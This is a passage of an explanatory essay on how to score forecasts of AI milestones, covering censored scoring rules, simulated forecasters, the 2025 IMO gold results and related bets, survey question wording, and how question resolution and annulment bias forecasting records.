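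The fault is easy to see when the judging date is fixed. Any probability the forecaster places after that date worsens her score if the event happens before it and never improves her score if the event happens later. She therefore does best to claim that the event is certain to happen by the judging date. For example, the forecaster with the straight line over sixteen years believes in 2022 that there is a 75% chance the event will come after the judging date, the start of 2026. If she reports her curve honestly, she expects a survival-CRPS of 0.98 years. If she moves that 75% to the judging date, she expects a better score of 0.42. Under the threshold-weighted CRPS she expects 0.42 either way, so misreporting doesn't help her.

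Rindt and colleagues also built an example with random judging dates in which the true distribution got a worse survival-CRPS (3.88) than a false one (1.65). The true distribution scored better under the censored log score.

A rater might instead keep only the forecast for the period before the judging date and rescale it to add up to 100%. De Punder, Diks and colleagues (2023), in *Localising Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, find that this is not strictly proper for that period either, because it discards the forecaster's view of whether the event would happen by then. If a third forecaster halved A's probabilities for every date through the end of year 4, giving a total of 15% instead of 30%, her rescaled forecast would be identical to A's. Merging the later dates into "not yet" keeps this difference.

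### A test with forecasters of known quality

People can rarely use real forecasts to check whether a score ranks forecasters correctly, because nobody knows who was best. Taggart, Loveday and Louis therefore simulated the failure times of 10,000 products. Each failure time is the sum of three independent random stages, which last 3, 2 and 1 months on average. Five invented forecasters each give a full probability distribution for every product's failure time.

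Lucy knows only how failure times vary across all products. Muli also knows how long the first stage of each product will last, and Hannah knows the lengths of the first two stages. All three make the best possible use of what they know. Penny and Omar have the same information as Hannah but misjudge the last stage, which Penny expects to last half a month on average and Omar three months. Hannah should therefore rank first, and Muli should rank ahead of Lucy.

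The table gives their average scores in months.

| Forecaster | CRPS, all failures known | CRPS, only failures by month 4 | Threshold-weighted CRPS, month 6 | Threshold-weighted CRPS, month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucy | 1.374 | 1.749 | 0.627 | 1.339 |
| Muli | 0.949 | 0.841 | 0.440 | 0.920 |
| Hannah | 0.495 | 0.315 | 0.232 | 0.479 |
| Penny | 0.576 | 0.237 | 0.275 | 0.558 |
| Omar | 1.001 | 1.127 | 0.380 | 0.943 |

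By month 4, about 21% of the products have failed. Scoring only those puts Penny first, even though she always expects failure too soon. Products that fail early tend to have a short last stage, so her forecasts for them look accurate. The same early-resolution bias distorts a record of settled questions. When Taggart and colleagues apply the survival-CRPS at month 2, it also puts Penny first, with a score of 0.005 against Hannah's 0.007.

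The threshold-weighted CRPS and the censored log score both rank Hannah first and Muli ahead of Lucy at months 6 and 12. Nearly half the products are still working at month 6, when the censored log score is 0.546 for Hannah and 0.711 for Penny.

The simulation is an easy test because it uses 10,000 independent products, so luck has little effect on the result. It shows that the scores produce the right ranking when there are enough events, but people rating AI forecasts seldom have enough.

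### Medians can be scored, but expected dates cannot

Many AI forecasters publish only a median, the date by which they give the event a 50% chance of happening. Taggart and colleagues prove that a rater can score medians and other quantiles properly before all the events have happened. The rater replaces any forecast or outcome date after the judging date with the judging date. For a median, the score is then half the distance between the forecast and outcome dates.

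Suppose three people gave medians of 2024, 2029 and 2045, and the event has not happened by the start of 2026. If each median refers to the start of the year, the first person's score is 1 year and the other two score zero. The rater cannot yet separate 2029 from 2045, because both medians imply only that the event had less than an even chance of happening by now.

The same thing happened in the simulation. At month 6, Lucy's and Muli's 90% dates both fell after the judging date for about 97% of the products. Even 10,000 cases were not enough to show that Muli was better, though 500,000 were.

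Earlier quantiles are more useful for distant events. With a 10% date, the score is 0.1 times the gap if the event comes later and 0.9 times the gap if it comes sooner. If the event has not happened by the start of 2026, a forecaster whose 10% date was the start of 2024 has a score of 0.2 years so far. The penalty for a short delay is small because she gave a 90% chance that the event would come after her 10% date. The rater can also score a range between two quantiles by adding the scores of its two ends.

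An expected date is different because it averages over the whole distribution, including times after the judging date. Suppose a rater judges two forecasts at the end of year 4. One person gives an 80% chance of the event at the end of year 1 and a 20% chance at the end of year 5. Another gives the same 80% but puts the remaining 20% at the end of year 11. Their expected dates are 1.8 and 3.0 years. Both fall before the judging date, but they differ only because of predictions about later years, which the rater cannot yet check.

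But the two people agree completely about what she will see in those four years, so whatever scoring rule she uses, they expect the same average score for any given answer. No rule can therefore make 1.8 the best answer for the first person and 3.0 the best for the second. Their medians, however, are both one year. Expected dates are also a poor summary of AI forecasts because any chance that the event never happens makes the average infinite.

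### What the final scores can still be

A rater can also work out how far the scores could move before a final deadline. Suppose A and B also gave probabilities for years 5 to 8, and the event has not happened by the end of year 4.

| | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 7 | Year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| B | 83% | 89% | 93% | 95% |

The Brier scores for the first four years are settled, and they sum to 0.14 for A and 1.12 for B. Depending on the outcomes for the other four deadlines, A's final sum will be between 0.80 and 1.40, and B's will be between 1.17 and 4.37.

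Although these ranges overlap, A has already won on this score, four years before the final deadline. The same event settles both forecasts, so the rater has to compare them under the same outcome. B's curve is higher than A's at every deadline, so the best outcome for B is for the event to happen immediately, in year 5. Even then, A finishes on 1.00 and B on 1.17. A later final deadline could give B time to catch up.

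For a forecast with yearly probabilities, the censored log score at the end of year 4 is a lower bound on the final log score. The probability of the year in which the event finally happens equals the probability of "not by year 4" multiplied by the probability of that year given "not by year 4". The second factor cannot exceed 1, so the final score cannot be better than 0.36 for A or 1.39 for B.

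The score has no upper bound unless the rater sets a minimum probability. The lower bound fails for exact dates, because a density can exceed 1. For example, someone who spreads a 50% chance evenly over one month has a density of 6 per year in that month, which gives a score of −ln 6, or about −1.79.

### How little one event can show

After four years without the event, the evidence favours A's forecast over B's by 2.8 to 1, because A gave a 70% chance of no event by then and B gave 25%. A's Brier sum is about an eighth of B's, which makes the evidence for A look much stronger than it is. If B's probabilities were exactly right, a quarter of such events would still not have happened by the end of year 4.

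If the event has not happened by the end of year 4, it cannot have happened by the three earlier deadlines, so the four noes count as one observation. Treating them as independent would wrongly give A a probability of 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.48 and B a probability of 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.05, a ratio of 10 to 1. Adding deadlines describes the forecast in more detail but does not add any events.

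A single event can easily give the worse forecast the better score. If B's forecast is exactly right, A still gets the better Brier sum whenever the event comes in year 4 or later, which happens 40% of the time, and gets the better log score 25% of the time. If A's forecast is exactly right, B gets the better Brier sum 20% of the time and the better log score 30% of the time.

Differences this large between forecasters are also unusual for distant events. Suppose one person gave the event a 2% chance of happening by the judging date and another gave it 6%. If it has not happened by then, the result favours the first person by 0.98 to 0.94, or 1.04 to 1. Yet the first may expect the event in 2035 and the second in 2090. Their predictions about later dates remain unscored, and *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) shows that no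 refinement of the method can change this. When every outcome has the same judging date, even a perfect score establishes only that the forecast is right up to that date.

The remedy is to use many events. If A and B differed this much on every question and A was right, ten independent events would typically favour A by about 100 to 1. AI milestones are seldom independent, so ten of them would provide less evidence.

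Taggart and colleagues faced a similar problem when they compared two flood forecasting systems at eight places along an Australian river system. Each system forecast when the water would reach a given height within seven days, but in more than 81% of the 665 forecast runs it did not reach even the minor flood level in that time. Because one storm can flood several places, they averaged the eight scores from each run before testing the difference. They also allowed for similarity between successive runs. For minor floods, one system still scored better, averaging 3.29 hours against the other's 3.74 (lower is better; p = 0.03).

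A rater of AI forecasts could likewise first average the scores for related milestones, such as several coding tests that a single new model might pass. Metaculus gives less weight to closely correlated questions in its tournaments for the same reason.

### Choosing the judging date

Rankings can change with the judging date. In the simulation, Omar scores better than Muli at month 6 (0.380 against 0.440, where lower is better) but worse at month 12 (0.943 against 0.920). Omar knows more about each product, which helps him most at early deadlines. At later deadlines, his tendency to expect failure too late hurts his score more. Taggart and colleagues put the change at about 6.5 to 7 months, so Omar's forecasts are the better choice for decisions made before then, and Muli's for later ones. Under the censored log score, Omar is ahead at both dates.

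The ranking of A and B can also reverse without any new information. If the event happens in year 4, A has the lower, and so better, Brier sum at the end of that year, 0.54 against B's 0.62. A year later B has the lower sum, 0.65 against A's 0.90, because the sum now includes the deadline "by the end of year 5". The answer for that deadline was certain as soon as the event happened, and B had given it 83% while A had given it 40%.

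A rater can score a future deadline early only if the event has already happened, since the answer is then known. The survival-CRPS is flawed because it includes future deadlines for events that have happened but not for events that haven't.

A similar problem affects forecasters who update their probabilities over time. Metaculus averages their scores over a question's whole life. Its example is whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030, a question that can resolve early only as "yes". If the average stopped at the landing, a forecaster could gain by saying nearly 100% at first and lowering her forecast near the deadline. Metaculus therefore gives a score of zero to each day between an early resolution and the planned closing date, so that each day's weight does not depend on what happens.

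The judging date must also be independent of when the event happens, given what the forecasters could take into account. Jonkers and colleagues allow random judging dates, but their proof requires this condition. A rater breaks it if a striking piece of news prompts her to compare forecasts.

Suppose A's forecast is exactly right, and a journalist compares A and B only if the event happens within four years, in the year it happens. In the other 70% of cases, she publishes no comparison. B has the better log score in every comparison she publishes, and the better Brier sum in two thirds of them. Someone who writes only on the anniversaries of failed predictions introduces the opposite bias. A rater can avoid both biases by announcing the scoring dates in advance, for instance the first day of every year, and publishing the results even when the event has not happened.

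A fixed judging date also gives the CRPS the final deadline it needs for events that may never happen, because "never" is grouped with all dates after the judging date. The drawback is that someone who thinks a milestone is impossible and someone who expects it the day after the judging date can get identical scores.

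## How the wording of a question decides its outcome

A rater can use these scores only once she knows whether the event has happened. People can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether an AI milestone has been reached, because their forecasts used the same name for slightly different events.

### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students. Contestants get three problems in each of two four-and-a-half-hour sessions, and each problem is worth seven points. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced an AI system's result. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), both systems solved the first five problems, failed on the sixth and scored 35 out of 42, exactly the threshold for a gold medal. IMO graders marked Google's proofs, while three former medalists marked OpenAI's for the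 company. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison quotes OpenAI's statement that its model kept to the contestants' time limits, had no tools or internet access and wrote its proofs in ordinary language.

Some forecasts of when an AI would win gold at the IMO used the rules of the IMO Grand Challenge. Those rules required proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step, and the check could take at most ten minutes. The AI had the same time as a human and got no partial credit. It also had to be open-source and released before the first day of the contest.

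Neither of the July results met these rules, because both systems wrote in ordinary prose and neither company had released its system. The Lean requirement came from how researchers then expected a machine to succeed. Under the plan described in Quanta Magazine (2020), mathematicians would write detailed formal proofs of old IMO problems, and the team would extract strategies from them and train an AI to search for a winning combination of those strategies. In 2025, general language models reached the score by a different method.

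### How Christiano and Yudkowsky settled their bet

The best-known forecasts of this event came from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. They bet on whether an AI built before the contest would be able to win gold, under the Grand Challenge's time limits, in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put his own probability below 8% and Yudkowsky's above 16%. The bet left out the open-source rule, which Yudkowsky had called a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could produce a "no" even if the capability existed.

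The play-money prediction market Manifold had a question about the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, and shortly before the 2025 contest Christiano explained in its comments what he would accept. Proofs could be formal or in ordinary language, and a company could grade its own if the grading looked defensible. "Built before the IMO" meant that the software and the computing cluster existed and that someone had already chosen which version to enter, so a company could not try a hundred systems and report the one that won. He would give a company the benefit of the doubt if it made its attempt within a week of the contest and nothing suggested that it had adjusted its system afterward.

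The July results qualified on those terms. A commenter on Christiano's post reports that the Manifold question resolved "yes", with Christiano's confirmation. If the forecasts were exactly 8% and 16%, Christiano's log score is 2.53 nats and Yudkowsky's is 1.83, where lower is better. The gap is one bit because Yudkowsky gave the outcome twice the probability. If the answer had been "no", Christiano would have scored better, with 0.08 nats to Yudkowsky's 0.17, but the gap would have been only about an eighth of a bit.

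Yudkowsky would therefore lose if someone graded the pair by the original Grand Challenge rules. That would be unfair, because he objected to the open-source rule when he noticed it and said that his 16% was for the technical capability.

Christiano also gave a probability below 4% that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years. He defined the hardest problem as problem 6, but problem 3 would count instead if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. In 2025 problem 6 was combinatorics, and neither system solved it. The results that lost him the bet on gold were therefore consistent with his other forecast.

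The exception mattered the year before, in 2024, when Google DeepMind's systems reached a silver-medal score. They solved problem 6, the hardest for human contestants, only five of whom solved it. But problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so Christiano's rule selected problem 3, which the systems failed to solve. They also exceeded the time limit. Christiano said he would rather have picked the hardest problem after seeing the test, but thought it better to commit to a procedure.

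Christiano's two forecasts differed because a gold medal depends partly on which problems come up. One commenter, a former IMO silver medalist who had served on the jury of a similar contest, thought that a program with specialised methods for geometry and certain kinds of equation might have scored 35 points at the 2015 IMO without coming close to solving problem 6. A gold medal is easier to check than "can solve very hard problems", but it is a less direct test of whether a language model could do hard combinatorics, which Christiano doubted.

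Even the two bettors had not quite agreed on the deadline, though the July results made the difference irrelevant. Yudkowsky's wording required the capability to exist "by end of 2025", while Christiano's required an AI built before the contest. Christiano said he would have raised his probability to about 10% if companies could attempt the 2025 problems until the end of the year. He added that if Yudkowsky had claimed victory on a result from that autumn, the two of them would not have been predicting the same event.

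Months earlier, traders had also disagreed about whether a new model that solved the 2024 problems in early 2025 should count. One thought it should if it had never seen the problems, because that would settle the bet at least in spirit. Another replied that the model had to exist before the contest it was tested on. Christiano agreed with the second trader and said he would judge only by the 2025 contest.

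### Other questions about the same medal

Other forecasting questions on the 2025 contest had conditions that the bet lacked.

Metaculus' question *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) was still open in August 2025, after both July results, with an estimate of August 15, 2026. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a bet against the entrepreneur Michael Vassar that used similar criteria but didn't require the AI to be open-source. Either July result would satisfy those criteria. The two bettors had also named someone to settle any disagreement.

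*AI wins Math Olympiad in 2025*, on the betting site Polymarket, would resolve "yes" if "any AI" got a gold medal by the end of the year, which appeared much looser, but its rules named the Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad as resolution sources. The second is a fund that the trading firm XTX Markets created to encourage a publicly shared model, with a $5 million grand prize for gold-level performance. Neither July system was publicly shared. "Yes" shares, which would have paid a dollar each, last traded at a tenth of a cent, so the question evidently resolved "no". More than 900 people had traded on it. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year* also listed the Grand Challenge committee and XTX Markets as sources.

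Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* also seems to have resolved "no", but its creator had to defend the decision. After the contest, some people claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already public, could solve five of the problems with a carefully designed series of prompts. The creator replied that no public model had come close to gold in an independent evaluation, and he doubted that anyone could have designed the prompts without knowing the solutions. He offered to pay "yes" bettors twice what they would have won if the same prompts reached gold or nearly gold on the 2026 problems. This is a sensible test because nobody could have fitted the prompts to problems that did not yet exist.

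Manifold's *Will an AI score 1st place on International Math Olympiad (IMO) 2025* also had a different outcome because it set a higher bar, requiring as many points as the best human. Some students had perfect scores, so 35 points could not be enough.

The conditions of an attempt can affect the result as much as the system does. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who imagined a human team whose leader gives them several days per problem, rewrites the problems in a more convenient form, lets them work together and submits only their best answer. The students would still have produced every solution, but a team that might miss bronze under normal conditions could reliably reach gold. If no solution were good enough, the leader could withdraw the team without anyone knowing it had taken part. Tao therefore declined to comment on self-reported results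 whose methods the companies had not disclosed in advance.

For formal proofs, the wording of the problems also matters, because somebody has to translate them into Lean. Myers (2025) published translations in *IMO 2025 problem statements* and noted that all five problems outside geometry asked contestants to determine something, not only prove a given claim. Christiano's terms ruled out including the answer in the translation, which would remove part of the work. Myers argued that reporting formal results from several AIs without a common translation deserves criticism, because it makes comparison impossible.

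### Questions with several parts

A question that combines several tests can stay open long after AI has passed most of them. Metaculus has two such questions on general AI. The one on "weakly general" AI requires a single system to do all of the following:

- pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which a program has to convince judges through written conversation that it is human;
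- score at least 90% on a hard version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics part of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

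The Loebner contest last took place in 2019, and no program ever won the silver prize. The Metaculus question can still resolve, because the words "of the type" allow someone else to run a similar test. But Metaculus would have to decide whether the test was long enough and the judges skilled enough.

The SAT condition requires a 75th-percentile score in mathematics from a model trained on fewer than ten SAT exams. The question gives that percentile as 600 out of 800 in 2016, and OpenAI reported a score of 700 for GPT-4 in 2023. But companies train such models on so much of the internet that they would struggle to show that a model had seen so few exams. The limit made sense in 2020, when it was meant to exclude programs drilled on the test, but it now excludes nearly every leading model, whatever its ability in mathematics. The game condition may go untested, since companies have little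 reason to have a general model play a 1984 video game.

The question about the "first general AI" is more demanding. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to expose it, and assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car. It must also average 90% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in each, and solve 90% of the interview-level programming problems in the APPS benchmark on the first attempt. Leading models have averaged over 90% on MMLU, but that is little evidence of when a system will be able to assemble the model car.

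Metaculus opened this second question in August 2020, but the paper that introduced APPS only came out in 2021, so the first forecasters cannot have read the current criteria. A chart of the forecasts from 2020 to today therefore combines answers to at least two versions of the question. As of July 2026, Metaculus had resolved neither question.

### A bet claimed too early

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader called Vitor $100 that AI image generators would learn to combine the elements of a scene correctly by June 2025. They agreed on five prompts, including one for an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat. The AI would make ten images for each prompt, and Alexander would win if at least one of the ten was correct in every detail for at least three of the prompts.

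Three months later, Alexander announced that he had won, using images from Google's Imagen. Imagen would not depict people, so the prompts used robots instead. Readers also disputed whether the images were right in every detail, and he withdrew the claim. He claimed victory again in July 2025 with images from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and that claim stood.

Replacing a man with a robot violates the bet's wording but hardly matters to its purpose, which was to test whether the model put the hat on the cat. The disputed details are harder to dismiss, because "in every particular" was meant to rule out near misses. A rater who accepted the first claim would record that the capability arrived in three months, while one who rejected it would record a wait of up to three years. Alexander wins either way, but the two raters would draw different conclusions about how fast image generators had improved.

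### The format of a question changes the forecast

Wording also affects what people predict. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), half the researchers gave the number of years until a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. The others gave the probability that it would be reached within a fixed number of years. Both formats ask for points on the same cumulative curve F(t), so the answers should agree. The table compares the median answers to the questions about jobs and about all human work, for years where both formats give a probability.

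| Milestone | Years ahead | Probability, when asked for years | Probability, when asked for probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver automated | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| Truck driver automated | 20 | 90% | 75% |
| Retail salesperson automated | 20 | 90% | 60% |
| Surgeon automated | 10 | 10% | 5% |
| Surgeon automated | 50 | 90% | 50% |
| AI researcher automated | 50 | 50% | 10% |
| One of the last occupations automated | 50 | 10% | 3.5% |
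| All tasks (HLMI) | 40 | 50% | 30% |
| All occupations | 50 | 10% | 3% |

The survey defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The comparison at 40 years exists only because of a typing error in a question that was meant to use 50 years, like the others.

AI Impacts assigned the question formats at random, so differences between the two groups of researchers are unlikely to explain the gaps in their forecasts. Asking for probabilities usually produces later forecasts, sometimes much later. If machines can't do an AI researcher's job after 50 years, the forecast from the format that asks for probabilities gets a Brier score of 0.01, and the forecast from the other format gets 0.25. If they can, the scores are 0.81 and 0.25. A rater who compares two surveys could easily mistake a difference caused by the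 question format for a difference in skill.

The effect is less regular for narrower milestones. Levermore graded this survey using only the answers given in years, but also compared the two formats on ten milestones where both covered the ten-year mark. Asking for probabilities gave later forecasts for five milestones, the same for three and earlier for two. For an AI writing a top-forty song, one of the five, the median answer was ten years when researchers were asked how long it would take to reach a 50% chance, but only 27.5% when they were asked for the chance within ten years. So a rater cannot correct for the format by moving every forecast by the same amount.

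The gap remained in the 2023 survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that researchers asked for years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. The headline date of 2047, which combines the two groups, was 13 years earlier than the combined date from 2022. That change is smaller than the 17-year gap between the formats, but it is still evidence that opinion shifted, because both surveys used both formats in the same way.

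Changing "tasks" to "occupations" had a much larger effect. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, but a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automatable only by 2116. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can presumably do every job, so the second date should not be later than the first, but it was later in all three surveys.

| Survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations | Gap |
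|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues do not know why. Before the question on all occupations, researchers had to consider four jobs and then think of one that would be among the last to be automated, which may have reminded them of difficult cases. Only the question on tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Whatever the reason, the researchers did not have one settled belief about when machines will surpass people. If HLMI arrives in 2050, someone could cite the answers to one question as accurate and the answers to the other as badly wrong.

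Asking about each year separately can produce probabilities that cannot all be right. In July 2025, Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023) showed 17% for 2025, 32% for 2026, 23.8% for 2027 and 35.8% for 2028 or later. These add up to 108.6%, although only one of the four can happen. A rater has to scale them down to total 100% before applying a log score to the whole set, and should say that she did.

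### When a new text is a new question

A workable test is to treat an edited question as new if some plausible course of events would settle the old and new wordings differently, however small the edit. Correcting a spelling mistake should not create a new question. Adding "open-source" to a question about IMO gold does, because the events of July 2025 would settle the original version and leave the new one open.

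In July 2024, the title of the Manifold question on the Christiano–Yudkowsky bet changed from "by 2025" to "by the end of 2025". The edit removed an ambiguity without changing the event, because the description already included the 2025 contest, which the old title alone could have been read to exclude. Still, the edit would have been safer a year earlier, because it came on the day traders learned of Google DeepMind's silver-level result, when a "yes" in 2025 had just become more likely.

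A new definition can spoil a comparison between surveys, as happened with researchers' forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The earlier surveys that AI Impacts knew of had median dates between 2035 and 2050 for something similar, while the closest question in 2016 gave 2057. Researchers might have become more pessimistic, but AI Impacts had also tightened the definition, partly out of concern that people had taken the old one to mean a fairly low level of performance. Nobody can now separate the two effects.

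The same survey series also shows how to avoid the problem. Grace and colleagues asked about 32 tasks in identical words in 2022 and 2023, and kept all the tasks from 2016 even where AI might already have done them. Wording therefore cannot explain why the 50% date moved an average of one year earlier between the two surveys (standard error 0.18 years).

### Linking the old series to the new one

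If a question has to change, whoever runs it can ask the same people both versions at once. Suppose a group gives 50% to the old version and 35% to the new, stricter one. A year later, the group answers only the new version and says 42%. Someone who compared that with the old version's 50% would see a fall, though the group has become more confident, rising from 35% to 42% on the new version.

A simple way to link the two versions is through log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which keeps the converted probabilities between 0 and 1. At the changeover, the old version is at 0 and the new one is at −0.62, a difference of 0.62. A year later, the new version is at −0.32. Adding 0.62 gives 0.30, so on the old wording the group's forecast would have risen from 50% to about 57%.

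This assumes the gap stays the same, which is often false. If the new version adds "open-source", the gap depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones, and becomes very large once a closed model has succeeded. The organisers should therefore ask both versions again every year or so until one of them resolves.

Forecasts on differently worded questions are easier to compare when the same people answer both. In July 2025, Metaculus' estimates were January 10, 2026, for a publicly available language model winning gold at the International Math Olympiad and June 21, 2026, for an open-source AI doing so. The 162-day gap could reflect how far forecasters expected open-source AI to lag, but some of it may come from differences in who answered. *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad* had only 15 forecasters at one point, while the open-source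 question had 284 in March 2025.

Asking the same people both versions of a question also reduces the noise. Suppose answers to each version have variance σ², and people's answers to the two versions have a correlation of 0.8. If 100 people answer both, the average difference has a variance of 2σ²(1 − 0.8)/100 = 0.004σ². If 50 people answer one version and 50 others answer the other, the variance is σ²/50 + σ²/50 = 0.04σ², ten times as much.

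People who see both versions of a question may adjust their second answer to fit the first. AI Impacts gave each person only one format throughout, which avoids this. An organiser can get most of the benefits of both designs by asking everyone both versions, with half the group answering the old one first and the other half the new one first. Comparing the two halves' first answers gives an estimate that the other version has not influenced, and comparing each person's two answers across the whole group gives a more precise one.

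A link like this can be used to follow a group's opinion over time, but not to score an individual, because nobody stated the converted 57%.

### Keeping forecasts with the text they answered

To score individual forecasters, the rater needs to know which version of the question each one answered. The platform should save every version with the time it took effect, and store each forecast with the version it answered. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to "an AI wins gold this year", and in March the organisers change "an AI" to "an open-source AI". A closed system then wins gold. Her Brier score is 0.16 on the question she answered, but 0.36 if the rater applies the new text to her old forecast. If she never returns to the site, her forecast should lapse in March, since her silence does not show that it applies to the new version.

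Organisers who replace a question usually stop following the original, but it still needs to be resolved. Resolving it would often take only a few minutes and would keep the early forecasts usable. These were made furthest ahead, so they are the most useful for learning about long-range accuracy.

If no record of a question's old wording survives, it is better to leave out the early forecasts than to guess. For the Metaculus question on the first general AI, that means treating the forecasts made before the criteria changed as a separate series.

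### The letter or the intent

People who settle questions have good reasons to follow the exact text. Forecasters can read it in advance, and nobody can change it to suit the outcome. On Polymarket, a trader who read the full rules could see that a closed system might win gold without the question resolving "yes". If the site had settled the question by its spirit instead, careful traders who relied on those rules would have lost money.

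But a question's exact wording can be a poor record of what a forecaster believed. Yudkowsky was predicting a capability, and so were most of the people who wanted to know his view. A "no" because the company kept its model private would reflect business strategy and give almost no evidence about AI's ability in mathematics. The Polymarket result is also a poor measure of how well traders foresaw AI progress, because it mainly shows how well they read the rules.

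Uncertainty about how the judge will read a question also makes forecasts less informative. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that some AI will win gold and a 10% chance that an open-source AI will. If she also thinks there is a 70% chance that the judge will apply the literal wording, which requires an open-source AI, her forecast should be 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 60% = 25%. That forecast gives her the best expected score, but a reader cannot recover either of her beliefs about AI from it.

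The literal wording of the question should normally decide prizes and bets, unless the parties agree otherwise, as Christiano and Yudkowsky did. A rater who wants to know who understands AI progress can also score the forecasts by their intent, provided that the forecasters stated it before the outcome was known. One trader on Manifold worried that one side of the bet might admit losing on the wording but claim to have been right in spirit. That would have been awkward for the market, which had to pick one answer, but a rater can and should publish both results.

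## Who decides the outcome, and how partial credit is scored

Somebody has to compare a question's wording with what happened, however carefully organisers wrote it. Organisers can apply the text strictly, or leave the decision to a named judge, a panel or a vote. If the answer is still unclear, they can withdraw the question or settle it at a value between 0 and 1.

### Strict readings, judges and votes

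A strict reading takes little effort and is predictable, but it can let a phrase nobody thought much about decide the outcome. One milestone in the 2016 survey of AI researchers was writing Python code for quicksort, a standard way of sorting lists. The survey specified a system "given only" a definition of a sorted list and some examples of quicksort sorting lists. OpenAI's Codex model could write this code by 2021, but it had been trained on public code that included quicksort. If "given" covers training data, Codex does not count. Levermore took the word to cover only what the system receives when someone uses it, and marked the milestone as reached.

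Strict rules can also be gamed. A company that wanted a "yes" could build a system for that one test.

A named judge can weigh circumstances that the question's writer did not foresee. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered forecasts from 169 experts and superforecasters. One question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters estimated a 1% chance and experts in the field estimated 9%.

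These estimates combine a belief about AI with a belief about Bostrom. Suppose one forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance of AGI by 2030 and a 60% chance that Bostrom would say so if it existed. Another thinks the chances are 20% and 90%. If neither expects him to say AGI exists when it doesn't, both should answer 18%, which hides their disagreement about AI. A "no" in 2030 will also be hard to interpret, since Bostrom might hold an unusually strict view of AGI or simply not have commented.

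A single judge can also fall ill, lose interest or give in to lobbying. Before the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, Christiano reduced uncertainty about his own judgment by explaining how he would treat several doubtful cases.

A panel's decision depends less on any one person. If three judges are each wrong 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. But if all three rely on the same mistaken news report, the majority is wrong as often as any one of them. Experts' time is also expensive, and whoever picks the panel can pick friends. One forecasting contest promised to consult at least three independent people about contested questions, without telling them who the participants were or what the organisers hoped to find. In a proposed AI Forecasting Resolution Council, a group of experts would have done similar work for AI questions.

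A vote by a larger group can settle a question that nobody has defined precisely. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. But a small shift in opinion, from 49% to 51%, changes the answer from "no" to "yes". A change in membership can also change the answer, even if nobody changes their mind. If 45 of 100 panelists agree that AGI exists, and ten people who agree replace ten sceptics, the share rises to 55%.

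Panelists who also made forecasts have a reason to vote for the outcome they predicted. Organisers could pay voters for agreeing with the majority, but voters would then try to guess how the others will vote, and could collude.

### How annulment distorts a record

*Annulment* means withdrawing a question so that nobody gets a score on it. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) put the historical annulment rate on Metaculus at about 8% in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. Annulment is less neutral than it looks, because the forecasters lose their work and the remaining record can be biased if the unclear cases differ from the clear ones.

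Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% probability to each of 100 events. Fifty clearly happen, 30 clearly do not, and the organisers annul the other 20. A fuller investigation might find that in most of those 20, a system either fell just short or succeeded but left some doubt about a detail.

| The 20 unclear cases | Events that happened, of 100 | Rate in the record after annulment | True error of the 60% forecasts |
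|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly near-misses (2 happened) | 52 | 62.5% | 8 points too high |
| Mostly near-hits (18 happened) | 68 | 62.5% | 8 points too low |

Her record is identical in both cases, and she looks almost perfectly calibrated. Annulling questions raises the apparent rate of "yes" by a(k − u), where a is the share of questions annulled, k is the rate of "yes" among the questions kept, and u is the rate among those annulled. In the first row, this is 0.2 × (0.625 − 0.1), or 10.5 percentage points.

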